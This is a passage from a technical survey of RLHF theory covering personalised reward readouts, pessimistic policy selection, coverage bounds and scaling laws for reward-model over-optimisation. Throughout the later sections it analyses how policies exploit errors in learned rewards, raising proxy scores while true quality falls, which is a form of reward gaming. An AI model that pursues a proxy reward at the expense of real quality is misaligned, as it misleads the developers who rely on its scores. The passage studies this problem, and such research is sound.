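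Fitting a new last layer for each person on the single reward model, with ten comparisons, gave only 62.9%. Barreto and colleagues conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters don't capture how people differ. But that layer had 1,024 weights to fit and the personal readout only 32, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the features. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given ten of a person's choices in the prompt, did no better than chance.

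These people fit the model's assumptions almost perfectly, since each one's reward is linear in 13 common properties. In a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used eight or ten existing reward models as the "people" and held one out at a time. The personal readouts matched or beat the single reward model in most cases. However, the researchers had first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the models disagreed with the majority, and this filtering favours personalisation.

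### When one readout is enough

If everyone has the same preferences, personal readouts only add weights to estimate, and Barreto and colleagues' bound generally gets worse. One readout can also be enough when people differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the Borda order matches the order of average rewards if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every response, under a mild condition on that noise. And with too few comparisons per person, estimating real differences may add more loss than accounting for them removes. By the d/(2n) formula for fixed features, fitting eight personal weights to 15 comparisons without a penalty adds about 0.27 nats of loss per comparison. In the earlier example with 71% agreement, knowing the reward perfectly reduced the loss by only 0.14 nats.

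Data from real annotators has so far given little support for personal readouts. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's readout into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, over frozen features from the reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. On Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per person, the common part alone raised accuracy 3 points above the original reward model's 64%. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by 0.07 points, which is within noise, and restricting the test to people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons made no difference. For people absent from training, fitting a deviation from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and fitting it from more comparisons never beat the common readout. Personal deviations also gave no reliable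 benefit on PRISM, which has far fewer comparisons per person.

The method can find personal differences when they are large. On simulated people with opposing tastes, a person's own readout ordered 91% of pairs correctly, while a common readout ordered 52% correctly. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposing preferences in real embeddings from PRISM, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

They also traced some of the earlier evidence for personalisation to a formatting error. LoRe, a 2025 method with the same kind of shared directions, had higher reported accuracies, but its released code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Correcting this lowered accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model.

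Other reported gains are modest. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shares part of a LoRA update across people and reaches 74.65% accuracy on comparisons of Reddit summaries, against 73.25% for the best competing method.

The failure on real annotators could mean that people differ less than the simulations assume, or in ways that a linear readout can't express. The frozen features could also be the cause, since ordinary reward models learn from pooled comparisons and may lose differences between people. Galatolo and Beloucif found that alignment on mainstream data shrank the differences between groups in a model's activations. A fair test would train the backbone with rater identities on comparisons from real individuals. Barreto and colleagues trained the backbone on simulated people's comparisons, while Eldagla and colleagues used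 real people with a frozen backbone.

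## From reward error to the behaviour of a policy

As the opening section showed, a reward model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still lead a greedy policy to the worst answer. The risk grows during policy training because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the comparisons and favours the ones that the reward model overrates.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model answers a prompt with output A 49% of the time, output B 49% and output C 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant cue that is strongest in C, so it scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If we draw pairs of different outputs from the language model, this reward orders 92% of them correctly, because nearly all of them pair A with B.

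The table shows how a policy changes as the temperature β falls. The policy multiplies each output's original probability by e^(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward. The second column gives the policy's KL divergence from the original model, the usual measure of how far a policy has moved.

| Temperature β | KL divergence (nats) | Share of output C | Average learned reward | Average acceptability |
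|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 0.60 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Greedy | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The learned reward increases with each row of the table, while acceptability rises at first and then falls below its starting value. This pattern is called over-optimisation.

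### A greedy policy that more data does not fix

In that example the learned reward is permanently wrong. Zhu and colleagues showed that a greedy policy can also fail when the true reward is linear in known features and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Their example has one prompt and four responses. The true readout is (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the third feature is zero for every response, so only the first two weights matter. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The last two columns give the fitted rewards when n is large.

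| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if 2 beat 3 | Fitted reward if 3 beat 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.36 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.46 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 determine the second weight accurately, but the first weight depends on a single comparison between responses 2 and 3. Response 2 is truly worse by 1, but an annotator still prefers it with probability sigmoid(−1), or 27%. When that happens, minimising the training loss pushes the first weight as high as the norm limit B = 2 allows. The greedy policy then picks response 1, which is worth 1.0 less than response 4. The expected loss in value is therefore about 0.27, however large n becomes.

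Zhu and colleagues state that the loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof covers only n above 500, but the claim also holds for smaller n. The single choice fails to make the first weight positive only if response 1 wins at least six comparisons and more than 80% of them, which has a probability of at most about 2%.

The estimation lemma from the section on known features still holds here. The first weight is off by about 2.4, but the lemma scales that error by 1/√n, to 0.024 at n = 10,000. Counting how often each response appears would not reveal the problem either, since responses 1 and 2 appear in almost every comparison. The data contain little information about how those two compare with the other responses.

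### Acting on the lowest plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. The lemma gives a radius f around the fitted readout θ̂ that contains the true readout with high probability. For each policy, their estimator takes the lowest average reward that any readout within this radius would assign:

pessimistic value = θ̂ · u − f √(uᵀ Σ⁻¹ u), with u = φ̄ − v.

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, Σ is the covariance matrix from the lemma, and v is a reference vector that the developer chooses. Subtracting v changes the penalty but not which policy scores highest under θ̂. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

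In the four-response example, with v = 0, the square root is close to 1 for response 4 and about √n for response 1. Setting the lemma's unspecified constant to 1 and asking for 95% confidence gives f ≈ 46/√n. Response 1 then has a pessimistic value of about 1.5 − 46, or −45, for any n, while the penalty on response 4 shrinks towards zero as n grows. Response 3 has no penalty and a value of 0, so the pessimistic policy picks it and loses only 0.1. This continues until n reaches about 220,000 comparisons, when the pessimistic value of response 4 becomes positive.

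The general guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy loses at most

C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ) × √(u*ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ u*),

where u* is the vector u for the best policy. The first factor is the lemma's bound, in the same notation, and the second measures coverage.

With high probability the true readout lies within the radius, so no policy's pessimistic value exceeds its true value. Because the chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value, its true reward falls short of the best policy's by at most the gap between the best policy's true and pessimistic values. The comparisons therefore only have to cover the best policy's responses, not every response that might receive an inflated score. The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data do not cover the best policy, the chosen policy still does at least nearly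 as well as any policy they do cover.

No method can do much better in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues proved that, for any method, some problem with a coverage factor of at most Λ causes a loss of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Their construction has d/3 prompts with three responses each. Response 1 is slightly better or slightly worse than response 2, independently for each prompt, and only a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve response 1. With Λ = 10, the learner must therefore work out which of the two is better on every prompt from 2% of the data.

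The estimator cannot be used directly when the reward is a neural network. Zhu and colleagues point to the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF as a practical substitute, because it keeps the policy near responses that the comparisons cover. Another substitute is to train an ensemble of reward models and treat a score as unreliable when they disagree. But *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) notes that ensemble members that share pretraining make correlated errors, so they can agree on a wrong score.

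With a KL penalty, explicit pessimism may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that a learner with a KL-regularised objective can act directly on its estimates and still learn efficiently, probably because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy can raise no response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), so comparisons sampled from the starting model cover every policy that could be optimal. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, so this coverage can be very thin. It would not help in the four-response example, where one of the comparisons that matter occurs only once, whatever n is.

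### When a small average error protects a policy

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage for any reward model, linear or not. They assume that true and learned rewards lie between 0 and 1. The reward model's training error is its root-mean-square error on the responses used to train it. Their coverage coefficient is

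C(π) = √( average over training responses of (probability under the policy / probability in the training data)² ).

For any policy π, the gap between its average learned reward and its average true reward is at most C(π) times the training error, where C(π) measures how far the policy's distribution of responses is from that of the training data. C(π) equals 1 if the two distributions are the same, and it is infinite if the policy produces responses that the training data could never contain.

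Suppose a reward model is exact except that it overrates 1% of the training responses by 0.5. Its training error is √(0.01 × 0.25) = 0.05. If the policy learns to produce those responses half the time, C(π) is 5.02, and the lemma bounds the gap at 0.251. The actual gap is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the bound is nearly tight in this example, where all the error is on the responses the policy learned to favour.

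Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. If no two responses tie, its coefficient is C(π) = n/√(2n − 1), which grows as about the square root of n/2. With a training error of 0.05, the lemma's bound on the gap is 0.14 at n = 16 and 1.12 at n = 1,000. The second bound is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1.

The lemma also shows when low training error limits regret. A policy that maximises the learned reward does at least as well on it as the best policy does. Its regret is therefore at most the best policy's gap plus its own, or

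(C(best policy) + C(learned policy)) × training error.

If both coefficients are moderate, an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. If the learned policy can concentrate on responses that were rare in the data, the guarantee fails even when the data cover the best policy well. Pessimism restores the guarantee in this case.

Tang and colleagues define training error on the scores of single responses, and they note that developers usually cannot observe it from comparisons. In the four-response example it is large, because responses 1 and 2 make up nearly all the data and the fitted reward overrates both by 2.4. Comparing the two with each other can't reveal an error they share. A low comparison loss implies a low training error only if the pairs also connect the responses well, for the reasons given in the section on connectivity. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt also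 counts as training error, although it changes no policy.

### Bounds for the whole pipeline

Tang and colleagues use the lemma to bound the gap between the score a developer computes during policy training and the true objective. The computed score uses the learned reward, a finite sample of prompts and an estimated KL penalty. The penalty is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. Because a few extreme ratios can destabilise training, developers often clip the log ratios to the range from −τ to τ.

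For a fixed policy, N prompts and K sampled responses to each, the gap is at most the sum of three terms with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Sampling:** (1 + 2βτ) × ( √(log(4/δ)/(2N)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2NK)) ), where β is the weight of the KL penalty.
- **Reward shift:** C(π) times the reward model's training error.
- **Clipping:** β times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratios.

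With β = 0.1, τ = 5, 10,000 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 0.059. The reward-shift term in the example above, 0.251, is over four times as large, and using more prompts does not reduce it. Clipping also weakens the penalty on the responses whose probability has risen most. Here, a response that has become e^10 times more likely gets the same penalty as one that has become e^5 times more likely. The comparisons probably provide the least information about such responses.

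Because developers choose a policy after seeing its scores, a second theorem loosens the bound to account for that choice. Picking the best of 100 saved checkpoints raises the sampling term from 0.059 to about 0.088. Tang and colleagues also derive a clipping rule from the bound, which in this example would clip the most extreme 5.9% of log ratios. Their main paper contains no experiments. The bound also gives no rate at which error falls as the number of comparisons grows, because comparisons affect it only through the training error and the coverage coefficient, which it takes as given.

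Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, prove a rate for policy optimisation. They assume that the reward is linear in fixed features φ and that the learner sees true rewards on its training prompts, so their bound does not cover reward-model error. In the bound, n is the number of prompts, not comparisons. The policy is the reference model reweighted by e^(θ · φ), and the learner adjusts θ to maximise reward minus a KL penalty.

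The analysis uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the result changes when we replace one training prompt. If the change is small for every prompt, the learner cannot have fitted the quirks of its sample, so it performs about as well on new prompts as on the sample.

Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that, if the features vary in every direction and there are enough prompts, the true readout is the only point in the allowed region where the gradient is zero. The gradient is a covariance matrix times (θ* − θ), so it can be zero elsewhere only if the matrix has no inverse. The required number of prompts is large, about 2 × 10^14 by the formula when there are 4,096 features, the feature vectors and true readout have norm at most 1, and the variance is spread as favourably as possible.

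Their main theorem relaxes this by assuming that the directions seen in training cover every feature vector except for a remainder of size about 1/n. The loss relative to the best policy then falls as 1/√n, up to logarithms. Li and colleagues call the result dimension-free, but its constant contains the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix divided by a product of two smallest positive eigenvalues. If features of norm at most 1 fill 4,096 directions, this ratio is at least 4,096. With 10,000 prompts, the stability bound is then at least 29, although the absolute value of the objective never exceeds 9.

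The rate extends to gradient ascent and stochastic gradient ascent, with extra errors of order T^(−1/4) and T^(−1/8) respectively after T steps. Matching the 1/√n rate takes n² steps for gradient ascent and n⁴ for the stochastic version, or 100 million and 10^16 steps for 10,000 prompts. In simulations with 24 and 32 features, the loss fell in line with 1/√n as the number of prompts n grew, and it also fell with more steps. These simulations support the theorem in the setting it assumes, where the reward is already correct.

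### Measurements of over-optimisation

Most later work builds on a measurement by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the results with the large model.

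With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the true reward follows

D(a − bD) for best-of-n, and D(a − b log D) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted for each setting. The best-of-n curve peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then held up to n = 60,000.

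Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave a higher true reward. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, whatever their size. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same result, so the same KL divergence does not correspond to the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

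Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the true reward, which is awkward for the view that the penalty is a form of pessimism. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and their default runs already included PPO's limit on step size.

They also considered whether random error in the proxy could explain the results. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to half a point of true reward on average. True reward would then rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. It did fall in their experiments, so the errors must have some other structure. Errors that grow as the policy leaves the training distribution, as in the coverage bounds, would produce such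 a fall.

Later work found the same curve in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for the true reward. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), reinforcement learning on legal reasoning raised a proxy reward while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had fallen by 43 percentage points. That proxy may not have been learned from comparisons.

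The logged KL divergence at step 45 was 0.007 nats. If this were the divergence over whole responses, accuracy could have changed by at most about 8 points between the two steps. The figure is therefore probably an average per token, or else part of the early drop in accuracy is noise. This ambiguity makes divergences from different papers hard to compare.

New comparisons on the policy's current responses directly address the cause of over-optimisation, because they bring the coverage coefficient back towards 1. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* cites a 2025 result that repeating RLHF in rounds reduces over-optimisation, with smaller gains each round.

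### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of data size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one and derive it from a simple model. In the model, each possible response has an independent Gaussian reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses admissible. If the data contain M comparisons and the policy stays within a KL divergence of K, its gain in true reward is at most

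σ √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ).

The limit from K arises because a policy close to its starting point cannot have selected very strongly among responses. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and any response outside the data has only average expected reward. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the m compared responses that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of m Gaussian rewards grows only as √(2 log m). If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times the data.

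Aouad and colleagues also constructed data sets and policies that achieve the same order of gain, with and without label noise. They conclude that the KL budget should grow like log M. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget would rise by 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means about ten times as many candidates.

To test the law, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M did nearly as well, at 99.0%, because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over this range. With the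 two larger proxies and noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better. The pattern also held when they replaced best-of-n with exponential reweighting. It held when they added noise that flipped a third of the labels, although log M then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The agreement is impressive, but it can't confirm the mechanism. The model assumes independent rewards, so comparing two responses gives no information about a third, and a learner can't generalise to responses it has not seen. The proxies in the experiment, however, scored new responses to new prompts. The parameter p loosely represents generalisation, but nobody has measured it.

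The bound also does not predict the decline. In the theory, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the reward given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the expected true reward. The gain levels off once K passes log(pM) but does not fall. With real proxies, the true reward falls because they give confident scores to responses on which they have little data.

### Whether any bound predicts the size of the effect

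None of these bounds predicts how much true reward a given policy will gain or lose. Aouad and colleagues come closest, but they fit the height and slope of their curve to the measurements, so the theory supplies only its shape. The pessimistic bound is far too large. If the best answer to a prompt differs from the reference vector by as much as a typical training pair's responses differ from each other, the coverage factor is about √d, or 64 for 4,096 features. With 10,000 comparisons and the mildest constants used earlier (LB = 1), the bound is then about 210, but no policy can lose more than 2. The value-gap bound for learned features was also far too large.

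Tang and colleagues' lemma might do better, since it can be nearly exact and its two inputs, the training error and the coverage coefficient, can be measured when a large reward model labels the comparisons. Researchers could compute both at each stage of such an experiment and compare their product with the observed gap between learned and true reward, but none of the works discussed here has done this. The test is harder with human annotators, because the training error is defined by true scores, which the comparisons don't reveal.
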